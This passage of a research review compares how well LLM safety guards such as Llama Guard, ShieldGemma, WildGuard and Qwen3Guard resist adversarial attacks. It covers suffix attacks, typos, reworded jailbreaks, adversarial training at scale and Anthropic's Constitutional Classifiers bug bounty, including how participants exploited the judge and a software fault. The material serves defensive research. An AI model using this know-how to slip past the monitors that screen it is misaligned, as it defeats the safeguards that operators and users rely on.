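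The larger version also scores higher in the other three families, with 65 points versus 7 for Granite Guardian 3, 34 versus 17 for Granite Guardian 3.1, and 30 versus 22 for ShieldGemma. This is the study's best evidence that larger guards are better at recognising disguised harmful content. Larger guards still offer limited protection, because an attacker who tried all eight variants would get between 74% and 100% of requests past them.

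On suffix attacks, differences between models of the same size were sometimes much bigger than any effect of size. Switching Mistral's assistant to the instructions written for MD-Judge cut its miss rate on requests with a one-token suffix from 89% to 15%. MD-Judge, which its developers fine-tuned from a Mistral model of the same size, missed 78%, so specialised training seems to have undone some of that improvement. Nobody added suffixes to the harmless prompts, so the 15% result may partly come from a tendency to flag anything. With a four-token suffix, Mistral's assistant missed 86% even under MD-Judge's instructions.

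### How far the results reach

Bassani and Sanchez warn that their good results don't prove robustness. All 100 requests were blatantly harmful, so a guard that catches them when disguised could still miss subtler requests. The prompts were all in English. The study also left out commercial moderation services and, because of hardware limits, open guards with many more than 10 billion parameters. It therefore can't rule out a benefit that appears only at larger sizes.

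The experiment also had no target model. This matters most for optimised suffixes, since an attacker needs one that gets past the guard and still jailbreaks the target model. The inventors of the search method used 20 tokens to jailbreak target models, many more than were needed to get past any guard here. Bassani and Sanchez think a single suffix could plausibly defeat both a guard and a target model, but they didn't test this.

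Other researchers can't yet repeat the study exactly. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) published with the paper, Bassani and Sanchez say they are withholding their materials until the field has largely fixed the weaknesses they found. They also say they used default settings for existing software packages. If that includes the guards' thresholds, a different threshold might change some of the comparisons, especially for ShieldGemma, which missed over a quarter of the plain harmful requests and flagged none of the plain harmless prompts.

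### Attacks on content that every guard had caught

One difficulty in comparing guards under attack is that they start from different miss rates. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, avoided this by attacking only items that all the guards in the comparison had already caught. Their benchmark contains over 100,000 items based on more than 150 published policies in eight fields, including finance, law and education. (It also goes by the name PolyGuard, but has nothing to do with the guard of that name.)

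GPT-4o wrote text to append to the harmful items and revised it in response to a guard's verdicts. This attack succeeded on 19.8% of items against WildGuard, 64.5% against a guard built on GPT-4o, 67.7% against NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive, 77.6% against the second version of MD-Judge, and 92.8% against a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian.

These differences did not show up in the guards' scores on unattacked content, where the five had average F1 scores between 71 and 75 across the benchmark's twelve groups of ordinary items. Granite Guardian had the highest average but was the easiest to defeat. The GPT-4o guard ran on by far the most capable general-purpose model, yet the attack still succeeded on nearly two thirds of the items. GPT-4o may have been at a disadvantage because it had written the attacks it faced, but the result does not support the idea that general capability alone makes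 a guard robust.

WildGuard's developers designed it to handle jailbreaks as well as ordinary harmful content, which may explain its lead. However, the comparison didn't include harmless items with attack text added. The results for Granite Guardian and MD-Judge in the Joint Research Centre's study raise the possibility that WildGuard would also flag harmless content with the same text attached.

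Kang and colleagues also found that attacks worked less often on more serious content. Among items based on the EU's AI Act, all the guards resisted attacks better when the item concerned a practice the Act bans outright, and WildGuard let almost none of those through. This supports Bassani and Sanchez's warning that their 100 blatant requests may make guards look more robust than they are on milder ones.

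### Newer versions of the same guard

Developers usually improve several things at once in a new version, including the training data and the underlying model. Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on unattacked content that broke Instagram's rules. The average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first generation to 0.605 in the fourth. Most of the gain came from kinds of harm the early versions barely covered, such as misinformation, where F1 rose from 0.045 to 0.692. On hate speech, a long-standing category, F1 peaked at 0.777 in the third generation and fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

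Outside social media, the newest version was sometimes much worse. On items about European data-protection law, Llama Guard 2 reached an F1 of 64.4 and Llama Guard 4 only 6.0. The difference probably has more to do with what each version's policy covers than with any loss of ability, but an operator who upgrades would still get worse results on these items.

Kang and colleagues also report that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version on their benchmark, with an average F1 of 0.485 compared with 0.423. They take this as a sign that scale alone doesn't make guards more resilient. But the smaller guard's score is close to what guessing would give. On items about biased computer code, it flagged 46% of the harmful ones and 47% of the harmless ones. The benchmark is balanced between harmful and harmless items, so a guard that flagged 46% of such items at random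 would have an F1 of about 0.48.

Bassani and Sanchez provide more useful figures on how new versions affect robustness, because they tested the first three generations of Llama Guard at similar sizes of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The share of plain harmful requests that the guards missed fell from 14% to 8% and then to 1%. When the requests contained typing errors, the miss rates were 48%, 50% and 20%. With a one-token suffix instead, they were 42%, 97% and 54%. Llama Guard 2 was better than its predecessor at recognising plain harmful requests but far easier to defeat with a single well-chosen token.

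## Ten guards tested on familiar and newly written prompts

Guard developers can train on any public test set, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the prompts. To check this, Young, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

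The public prompts consisted of 100 plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, 700 jailbreak prompts from two other collections, and 500 harmless messages. Of the new prompts, 135 counted as harmful and ten as harmless. More than half of the harmful ones presented the request as academic research (47) or as corporate work such as security testing (28). The rest ranged from emotional appeals to openly dangerous requests.

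Young gives separate results for nine of the guards. In the table below, the two accuracy columns are Young's, and the others are calculated from the published totals. The share of new harmful prompts caught is a range because Young doesn't say how many of the ten new harmless prompts each guard classified correctly.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new | False alarm rate |
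|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47–55% | 36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 46–53% | 34% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% | 43–50% | 12% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% | 29–36% | 9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 24–32% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48% | 22–30% | 6% |
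| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19–27% | 3% |
| Nemotron 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19–26% | 10% |

### How much of the drop is real

Young concludes that every guard did substantially worse on new prompts. But accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which differs greatly between the two sets. Harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one. A guard that let every prompt through would be correct only on the harmless ones, so its accuracy would be about 32 points lower on the new set with no change in its behaviour.

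This accounts for most of the 26-point drop in the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.2 also shows no clear loss on the harmful prompts alone. But Qwen3Guard's detection of harmful prompts fell by at least 53 points, far more than the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the new set. WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 also lost 30 points or more.

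Qwen3Guard fell from first place in accuracy on the public prompts to fifth on the new ones. The two guards that led on the new prompts had ranked near the middle and bottom on the public ones, and they had by far the highest false alarm rates. On Youden's index, calculated with each guard's overall false alarm rate, Qwen3Guard scored 20 to 28 points on the new prompts, while the two leaders each scored only 12 to 19. Granite Guardian 3.3 and WildGuard scored highest, at around 30 to 38 points. The two leaders therefore overtook Qwen3Guard on accuracy because they flag prompts more readily in general.

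Even this comparison is rough, because nearly all the harmless prompts were ordinary messages. A guard that rarely flags those might still flag a real security consultant's question, and ten new harmless prompts are too few to test for this.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts. This would favour guards that already did poorly on familiar ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 has the smallest drop of the nine, 6.5 points, largely because it caught only half of the familiar harmful prompts.

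### Why the new prompts got through

Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public test prompts (contamination), or on so much similar material that it learned their style (overfitting). The new prompts may also be harder. Young acknowledges that the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

There is little direct evidence of contamination. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector with a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench. Contamination could explain the gap, but the detector may instead have been designed for a different task. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested a detector from the same vendor that was designed to spot prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in a prompt to hijack the model, and it caught none of the plain harmful requests.

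Fomin's main experiment offers better evidence for overfitting. He trained small classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a classifier attached to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached an AUC of 0.996. When he tested on a dataset left out of training entirely, the AUC fell to 0.912. The familiar test prompts were not in the training data either, so the higher score came from training on similar prompts.

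Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could get the right answer just by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin is cautious about the cause, because disabling the 14 features most tied to particular datasets barely changed the AUC. Still, the result shows that a detector can lose accuracy on unfamiliar data even when no test prompts have leaked into its training.

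There is also good evidence that the wording of Young's new prompts made them harder. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and compared indirect, direct and blunt wordings of each. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Karne set every guard's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, so differences in operating point can't explain the results:

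| Guard | Indirect wording flagged | Blunt wording flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 94% |

The three guards also rank in this order on Young's new harmful prompts. Karne's test is probably the closest to a replication of Young's, and it suggests that indirect wording accounts for much of the drop. It doesn't rule out familiarity as a factor, because one of the three versions of each request kept its original public wording.

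Difficulty and unfamiliarity may not be separate explanations. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests in all three wordings, then tested it on unseen indirect requests that the target model would answer. The guard caught 98% of these, up from 24%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording. When the training included harmless prompts in the same range of wordings, the guard caught 89% of the harmful requests and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts. A model of the same size could therefore handle these requests well once its training covered them.

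Some of the misses in Young's test may not be mistakes. The published samples of new harmful prompts include a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix and a plea to a shop to bend its returns policy. Many guard policies would allow both. Young reports high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89), which shows that they applied the labels consistently, but not that the guards' policies prohibit the same content.

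Young, the study's only author, wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed and acknowledges this bias. The paper includes only samples of those prompts, so other researchers can't recheck the labels or repeat the test exactly. No replication seems to have appeared.

### Whether smaller guards do better

Young also reports that smaller guards beat larger ones from the same family, and suggests that larger models may memorise more of the public test prompts. The claim rests on two pairs of guards:

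| Guard | Harmful caught | Harmless passed | Accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 59.9% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 62.4% | 69.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 54.7% | 64.1% |

Overall accuracy favours guards that flag a lot, because 64.7% of the prompts were harmful. A guard that flagged every prompt would have outscored seven of the ten guards. The average in the last column gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight, and it shrinks the gap between the two Llama Guards from 11.5 points to 1.3. Most of the smaller model's apparent advantage therefore comes from flagging more prompts of both kinds, including more than a third of the harmless ones.

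Equal weighting doesn't fully remove the effect of the threshold, because a guard whose threshold is very high or very low gets a worse average than it could. A standard correction assumes that the guard's scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, then calculates the average at the best possible threshold. With this correction, the larger Llama Guard would reach about 72% and the smaller one 61%. The bell curves may fit these guards badly, so this doesn't prove that the larger one is better, but it does show that the accuracy figures are weak evidence about the effect of size.

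For ShieldGemma, the smaller model still leads by 5.5 points, or about 3 points with the bell-curve correction. That could be a real difference on these prompts, but it comes entirely from the public ones. On the new prompts, the smaller model caught 22% to 30% of harmful items and the larger one 24% to 32%. If larger models did worse because they had memorised public test prompts, the smaller model should lead on the new prompts instead.

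The ShieldGemma results may also depend on how Young ran the models. Young had them generate text and extracted a verdict with a set of rules, whereas Google compares answer probabilities. The smaller model's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven instruction formats, a much wider spread than the 7.7-point gap between it and the larger model. Young didn't try the other formats on the larger model.

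Young suggests that a guard whose accuracy stays steady across formats may also cope better with new attacks. In the same study, however, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across formats but dropped more than any other guard's on new prompts.

Other tests on altered or unfamiliar prompts mostly favour larger models. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which presents a competing guard, compares fifteen guards and runs each with its own published instructions and answer format. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports these results for Qwen3Guard on altered requests:

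| Parameters | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 21% | 12% |
| 4B | 18% | 4% |
| 8B | 15% | 5% |

The smallest model does worse on both measures, so its threshold can't be the reason. In Fomin's experiment, classifiers attached to Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters reached AUCs of 0.829 and 0.845 on datasets left out of training, compared with 0.912 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.920 for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. A partial test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave 0.910, so the benefit of size seems to level off. Neves and colleagues argue that varied training examples matter more than size, but general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion parameters beat their 47-million-parameter system on JailbreakBench. Bassani and Sanchez found more mixed results when they compared sizes, but smaller guards had no general advantage there either.

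### Guards that answered instead of classifying

Two guards sometimes answered a prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict. The Nemotron guard did this for 13.6% of the 1,445 prompts (about 200) and Granite Guardian 3.2 for 11.1% (about 160). Young found these cases with an automated search for long, conversational responses and checked a sample by hand. Some of the replies contained the kind of material the guards were meant to block.

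Young's explanation is that developers build these guards from chat models, whose original behaviour can resurface when the safety training is too weak. The test set-up may also have contributed, since a guard that receives its instructions in an unexpected form is more likely to act like an ordinary assistant. Untidy output is not unusual for guards that generate text. *ThinkGuard* (2025) shows one guard adding unrelated political content to its assessments and Llama Guard 2 appending repeated, conflicting labels.

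In most systems, the practical problem with this failure is that the operator's software receives no verdict, so it needs a rule for what to do with the prompt. Young describes the failure as more dangerous than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful text. That would be true if users could see the guard's output, but in most systems only the operator's software reads it.

That rule could greatly affect Granite Guardian 3.2's results. In Young's main results, it misses 50.1% of harmful prompts, but elsewhere Young reports that it allowed only 12.5%. Its error rate on harmless prompts is 34.3% in the main results and 25.7% elsewhere. Young doesn't explain the mismatch, which also affects the community version of the original Llama Guard. One likely reason is that the main results count every unreadable response as an error, while the lower figures count only clear wrong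 verdicts. *DARWIN* (2026) also counts unreadable verdicts as errors for every guard it tests.

If this is the reason, Granite Guardian 3.2 returned no readable verdict on about 38% of harmful prompts. An operator who let prompts through when the verdict was unreadable would miss half of all harmful prompts. Blocking them instead would reduce that to an eighth, but would mean blocking about a third of harmless prompts. The same guard could therefore look either weak or fairly robust, depending on how the surrounding software handles unreadable verdicts by default.

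## An experiment that changes only the size of the classifier

Released guard models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. To isolate the effect of size, an experiment has to keep the training data, the labels and the form of the verdict the same and vary only the number of parameters.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, mostly from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared text classifiers that differed only in size, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They found that size alone doesn't reliably make a classifier robust, while adversarial training helps at every size.

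### The classifiers and their tasks

The main experiments used Pythia, a family of ten open language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The team replaced each model's output layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that chooses between two labels. They then trained every model on the same 20,000 examples of a task. Some of the guards in Young's test returned unreadable verdicts, which these classifiers can't do. The team repeated part of the work on Qwen2.5, a more capable family, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

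There were six classification tasks:

- Spam: decide whether an email is spam.
- IMDB: decide whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful and Harmless: pick the better of two conversations with an assistant, by one of these two standards.
- PasswordMatch: decide whether two strings are the same.
- WordLength: decide which of two words is longer.

None of these six tasks exactly matches a guard's. Spam is the closest in form, since a spam filter also classifies text from people trying to get past it. Harmless is closer in subject, but no classifier reached 75% accuracy on it even without an attack. A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests.

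On Spam, classifiers of every size were almost equally accurate before the attacks, with 98.0% for the smallest Pythia model and 99.0% for the largest. The attack success rate counts only examples that the classifier had labelled correctly beforehand, so it doesn't penalise small models for ordinary mistakes. The attacks worked in both directions, for instance by making legitimate email look like spam, so a classifier that called anything odd "spam" would not have looked robust.

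The team used three suffix attacks, called RandomToken, BEAST and GCG. All three are adaptive, meaning they keep trying new text against the classifier under test. GCG is the strongest and needs access to the classifier's internals, which users of a commercial guard normally don't have.

### How the team counted compute

Both attacks and adversarial training cost compute, which the team measured in arithmetic operations. For a model with N parameters processing D tokens, they used two standard approximations:

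cost of reading = 2 × N × D

cost of training = 6 × N × D

Pretraining a Pythia model with N parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 1.8 trillion × N operations. Attacking a larger classifier always takes more compute, because each attempt runs a larger model. To compare sizes fairly, the team divided the compute used in each attack by the compute used to pretrain the model. N cancels out, so a millionth of pretraining compute is enough to train on 300,000 tokens, whatever the size of the Pythia model. The comparison is rougher for Qwen2.5, because the team had to estimate how many tokens each size was trained on.

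The attacker's compute is the amount used to attack one example, while the defender's is the amount used for all of adversarial training, including the search for attacked examples to train on.

### Size without adversarial training

Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, increasing the classifier's size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. On WordLength, size made no visible difference.

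With Qwen2.5, larger classifiers were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and the result on Helpful was unclear. Size generally had a smaller effect than with Pythia. This difference matters for guards because the Qwen2.5 models are close in size to released guards, while the smallest Pythia classifier is about a fourteenth the size of the smallest guard in the earlier comparisons.

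Chance also had a large effect in FAR.AI's first results, reported in July 2024 by Howe, Zając and colleagues in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*. Changing the random seed, or starting from a slightly earlier point in pretraining, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase did. If guards vary as much, comparing one small guard with one large guard shows little about the effect of size. This may partly explain why larger guards won some of Bassani and Sanchez's comparisons and lost others.

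On StrongREJECT, the larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently more robust. The team thinks this is because, unlike the classifiers, the chat models had already been through safety training.

### Reading a scaling curve

A scaling curve shows how one quantity changes as another is repeatedly multiplied, for example by ten. In this experiment, the curves show how attack success changes with attack compute. The team converted success rates to odds, so a 50% success rate becomes odds of 1 to 1 and 10% becomes 1 to 9. If p is the success rate and C is the compute, a straight line on their charts means

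log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

where b is a constant and a is the slope. Ten times the compute then multiplies the odds of success by 10 to the power a. With a slope of 1, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 9% of the time with ten times the compute. With a slope of 0.5, it would succeed only about 3% of the time.

One of the paper's charts shows GCG attacks on Pythia spam classifiers. Before adversarial training, an attack costing a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded 50% of the time. After a small amount of adversarial training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, so the odds had fallen at least ninefold. To get back to 50%, the attacker would need at least nine times the compute if the slope were 1, and at least 81 times if it were 0.5. (The paper gives the amount of adversarial training as 0.001% of pretraining compute. This looks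 too low, because its other charts of Pythia's training have axes marked from 0.01% upwards.)

Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute for classifiers of every size, with or without adversarial training. A guard that resists a short attack may fail against a longer version of it, so a measured success rate is informative only alongside the amount of compute the attacker used.

A lower slope means that the attacker gains less from extra compute. The team measured the slope for GCG at each Pythia size, then fitted a line to see whether it fell as the classifiers grew:

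| Task | Change in slope for ten times the parameters | Variation in slope explained by size (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.42 | 78% |
| Helpful | −0.33 | 80% |
| Harmless | −0.24 | 18% |
| Spam | −0.08 | 9% |
| PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0% |
| WordLength | +0.07 | 2% |

Only IMDB and Helpful show a clear benefit from size. With BEAST, the slope on Spam rose with size in both families. The paper's statement that larger models often scale better against attacks is fair, but the effect is too uneven to predict how a new classifier would perform.

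### Adversarial training at each size

In each round of adversarial training, the team attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a pool and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for classifiers of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

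Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total, because each round cost more. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the team's published data to estimate how quickly that cost grows. He registered his analysis plan before looking at the results, and calculated how much compute it took to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. The data covered Pythia classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters. On each task, the cost grew roughly as a power of size:

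| Task | Exponent (95% interval) | Cost at ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | 4.0 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) | 3.1 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.55) | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.54) | 2.2 times |

An exponent below 1 means that the compute needed for defence grows more slowly than the model. On Spam, it fell as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest that Canale analysed. The largest still needed over 30 times as much compute for defence as the smallest, but a tenfold increase in size cut the number of training examples needed by about 60%. A larger guard could suit a developer who relies on human testers to write attacks, because attacked examples may be harder to get than compute.

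In this part of the experiment, the number of training rounds varied as well as the size. The team gave the smallest classifiers 60 rounds and the largest five, to spend similar amounts of compute at each size. The attacks used in training grew stronger over the rounds, so they grew stronger more slowly for small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the cost for small classifiers, which would make the true exponents higher than his estimates. The four smallest classifiers all had the same number of rounds, but their results on Spam are too noisy to show whether he is right (an exponent of 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87).

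Adversarial training didn't widen the robustness gap between large and small classifiers either. All sizes improved at similar rates, so larger ones stayed ahead where they had started out more robust.

### Attacks that the training didn't cover

Training against GCG also protected classifiers of every size against a longer GCG attack and against the weaker BEAST attack. Size made little difference to how well the protection carried over.

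Size mattered more when the attack text moved to a new position. After training on attack text at the end of a prompt, large Pythia classifiers kept most of their robustness when it appeared 90% of the way through. Smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. With Qwen2.5, even the smallest model remained robust to the new position on the Spam task, but not on Harmless.

No classifier performed well against a prefix attack, where the adversarial text came at the start. Howe and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, and only once at each size because of the compute required. A much larger model might do better. But the test shows that a classifier can become very robust to the attacks it was trained on and still be weak when the same kind of text appears somewhere else.

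Training against RandomToken, a weak attack, gave limited protection against GCG, a strong one. GCG's success rate against small classifiers fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large classifiers improved less. In Canale's analysis, training against RandomToken did not bring GCG's success rate down to 10% at any size. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

### What changed after July 2024

*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, July 2024) covered only Pythia, four tasks and two attacks. According to its abstract, larger models "respond substantially better to adversarial training". The 2025 paper qualifies this, finding that larger models need fewer examples but more compute.

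In 2024, larger models seemed to settle at a higher level of robustness after 30 rounds of training, though the team warned that small models might catch up with more rounds. That conclusion also changed in the later experiments, where the attack success rate fell below 5% for every model size.

The 2025 paper reversed the 2024 finding on RandomToken. In 2024, only models above roughly 100 million parameters seemed to gain protection against GCG from this training, and the team suggested that larger models were learning a more general defence. In 2025, small models gained more. The later test ran GCG for 128 steps instead of 10, which may explain part of the difference. Citations of this work for the claim that only large models can generalise from weak attacks to strong ones rely on the superseded 2024 version.

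### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The team also calculated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of examples, and how that amount grows with the compute used for adversarial training.

For every size of classifier, the compute the attacker needed grew proportionally more slowly than the defender's compute. The charts use logarithmic scales on both axes, so a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's compute also doubles the compute the attacker needs. All the slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's compute by using only 41% more. The slopes were even lower when the attack text was in a new position.

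Larger classifiers shifted the balance towards the defender. When the defender used the same share of pretraining compute, the attacker needed a larger share to attack a larger classifier than a smaller one. If this trend continued, a large enough classifier would take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates from Pythia classifiers of up to 6.7 billion parameters and mainly one kind of attack, and the team presents it as a possibility.

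The slopes also don't account for how often each side must spend compute. A developer does adversarial training once and can then use the guard on every message, while the attacker's compute figure is for a single example. An attacker who wants one harmful answer may not mind using a lot of compute per example, but one who wants thousands would.

### How well the results apply to guard models

The results probably apply best to guards fine-tuned for a fixed classification task, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Howe and colleagues name moderation filters as one reason to study classifiers. But they didn't test attacks that use role-play, encoding or disguised wording, where understanding the text may matter more.

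Guards that follow a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, also depend on how well they interpret it. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested models that learned a task from their prompt instead of through fine-tuning. Models with less than 70% accuracy on ordinary examples had almost no robustness to attacks. Above that level, robustness tended to rise with model capacity, although parameter count alone was a noisy predictor. For a policy-following guard, size may therefore matter most up to the point where the model can apply the policy reliably.

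No published study seems to have repeated the full experiment on guard models by training one guard at many sizes and attacking each version adaptively. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) tested existing guards with an adaptive attack and found that larger versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were not consistently harder to defeat.

There is now better evidence that size helps against fixed attacks. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on 20 models from five families. One of the two probe designs came from Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, its guards trained against attacks. Wu and Wei measured error as one minus AUC. When Qwen2.5 probes judged whether statements were true, the error fell from 0.18 with the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.056 with the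 72-billion-parameter one. Each doubling in model size cut the error by about 14%, so halving it would take a model about 23 times as large.

A similar curve fitted the results of their jailbreak test, in which probes had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones inside the same jailbreak prompt. A probe couldn't do well just by recognising the jailbreak. But all 261 jailbreak prompts were fixed attacks. Together with Howe and colleagues' results, these findings suggest that size improves detection of disguised requests more reliably than it improves resistance to an attacker who adapts.

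### More reasoning instead of more parameters

A guard can also use more compute by reasoning for longer before it gives a verdict. This could help with disguised requests, but the evidence so far is mixed. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a guard system that reasons from a written policy and can repeat the process. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a second round raised F1 from 0.861 to 0.895. With OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, accuracy on 850 items fell from 91.8% to 91.4% after a second round, a difference of only three items.

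Written reasoning may not be necessary either. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard that reasons in its internal activations and writes out an explanation only on request. On a public set of jailbreak prompts, it missed 3.3% of attacks, slightly fewer than a guard that wrote out its reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) uses a similar approach at three model sizes. At each size, it scored a higher F1 on requests than GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, and used 82 to 167 times fewer reasoning tokens. The guards in these comparisons also differ in training, so we can't tell how much the reasoning itself contributed.

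*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may help explain the mixed results, although it studied language models in general. Extra reasoning improved robustness most in models that were already fairly robust, and did little or nothing for models that weren't. If guards behave the same way, longer reasoning would add to the benefits of adversarial training but couldn't replace it. Testing this would require running one guard with several reasoning budgets, before and after adversarial training, and letting the attacker adapt to each version.

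## A guard trained against attacks: Constitutional Classifiers

FAR.AI tested adversarial training on classifiers for tasks like sorting spam and film reviews. Anthropic trained guards for its own products in a similar way and paid people to try to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions on a subject. The paper concentrates on these because a non-expert building such a weapon would need correct answers at many successive steps.

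### From a written policy to a guard

The team starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the guard should block and allow. The list for chemical weapons allows school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model trained never to refuse then writes requests in every category and answers to them.

Next, the team translates and paraphrases these synthetic examples, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines several of these changes, while keeping the examples' meaning and labels. For the prototype, a language model also invented new attacks. The team dropped these attacks from a later version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden categories. Finally, the team adds ordinary harmless prompts and answers to the training data.

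The input guard is a language model that gives its verdict in words, as Llama Guard does. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the target model, because the output guard receives only the answer and might not be able to interpret an answer written in that code.

Like PGuard, the output guard scores an answer token by token so that the system can stop it midway. Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the team gradually changes how it calculates the score:

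score = (1 − ω) × score at this token + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Training on the highest score so far matches how the guard is used, since the system can't take back a decision to stop. But doing this from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then influences what the model learns. Verdicts in words were more accurate for both guards, but the team accepted some loss of accuracy in the output guard so that it could stop answers midway.

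### Human attackers against the prototype

Sharma and colleagues used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The team estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. A judge model counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards.

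None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five. Many of the best results exploited the judge, for instance with very long answers that happened to cover many of the points it checked for. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output guard flagged an answer.

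The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for real use. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the target model alone, 2% with the input guard added and 0.5% with both guards. Strictness alone doesn't explain this drop, because blocking 44% of prompts at random would only have cut the success rate to about 8%.

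The software developer Simon Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a strategy that works on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify their focus with a simple model of a project in which every step has to succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success at a step with full detail and 50% with half the detail. Their most successful participant got full detail on six of the ten questions, so they give an attacker a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half:

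chance of success per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

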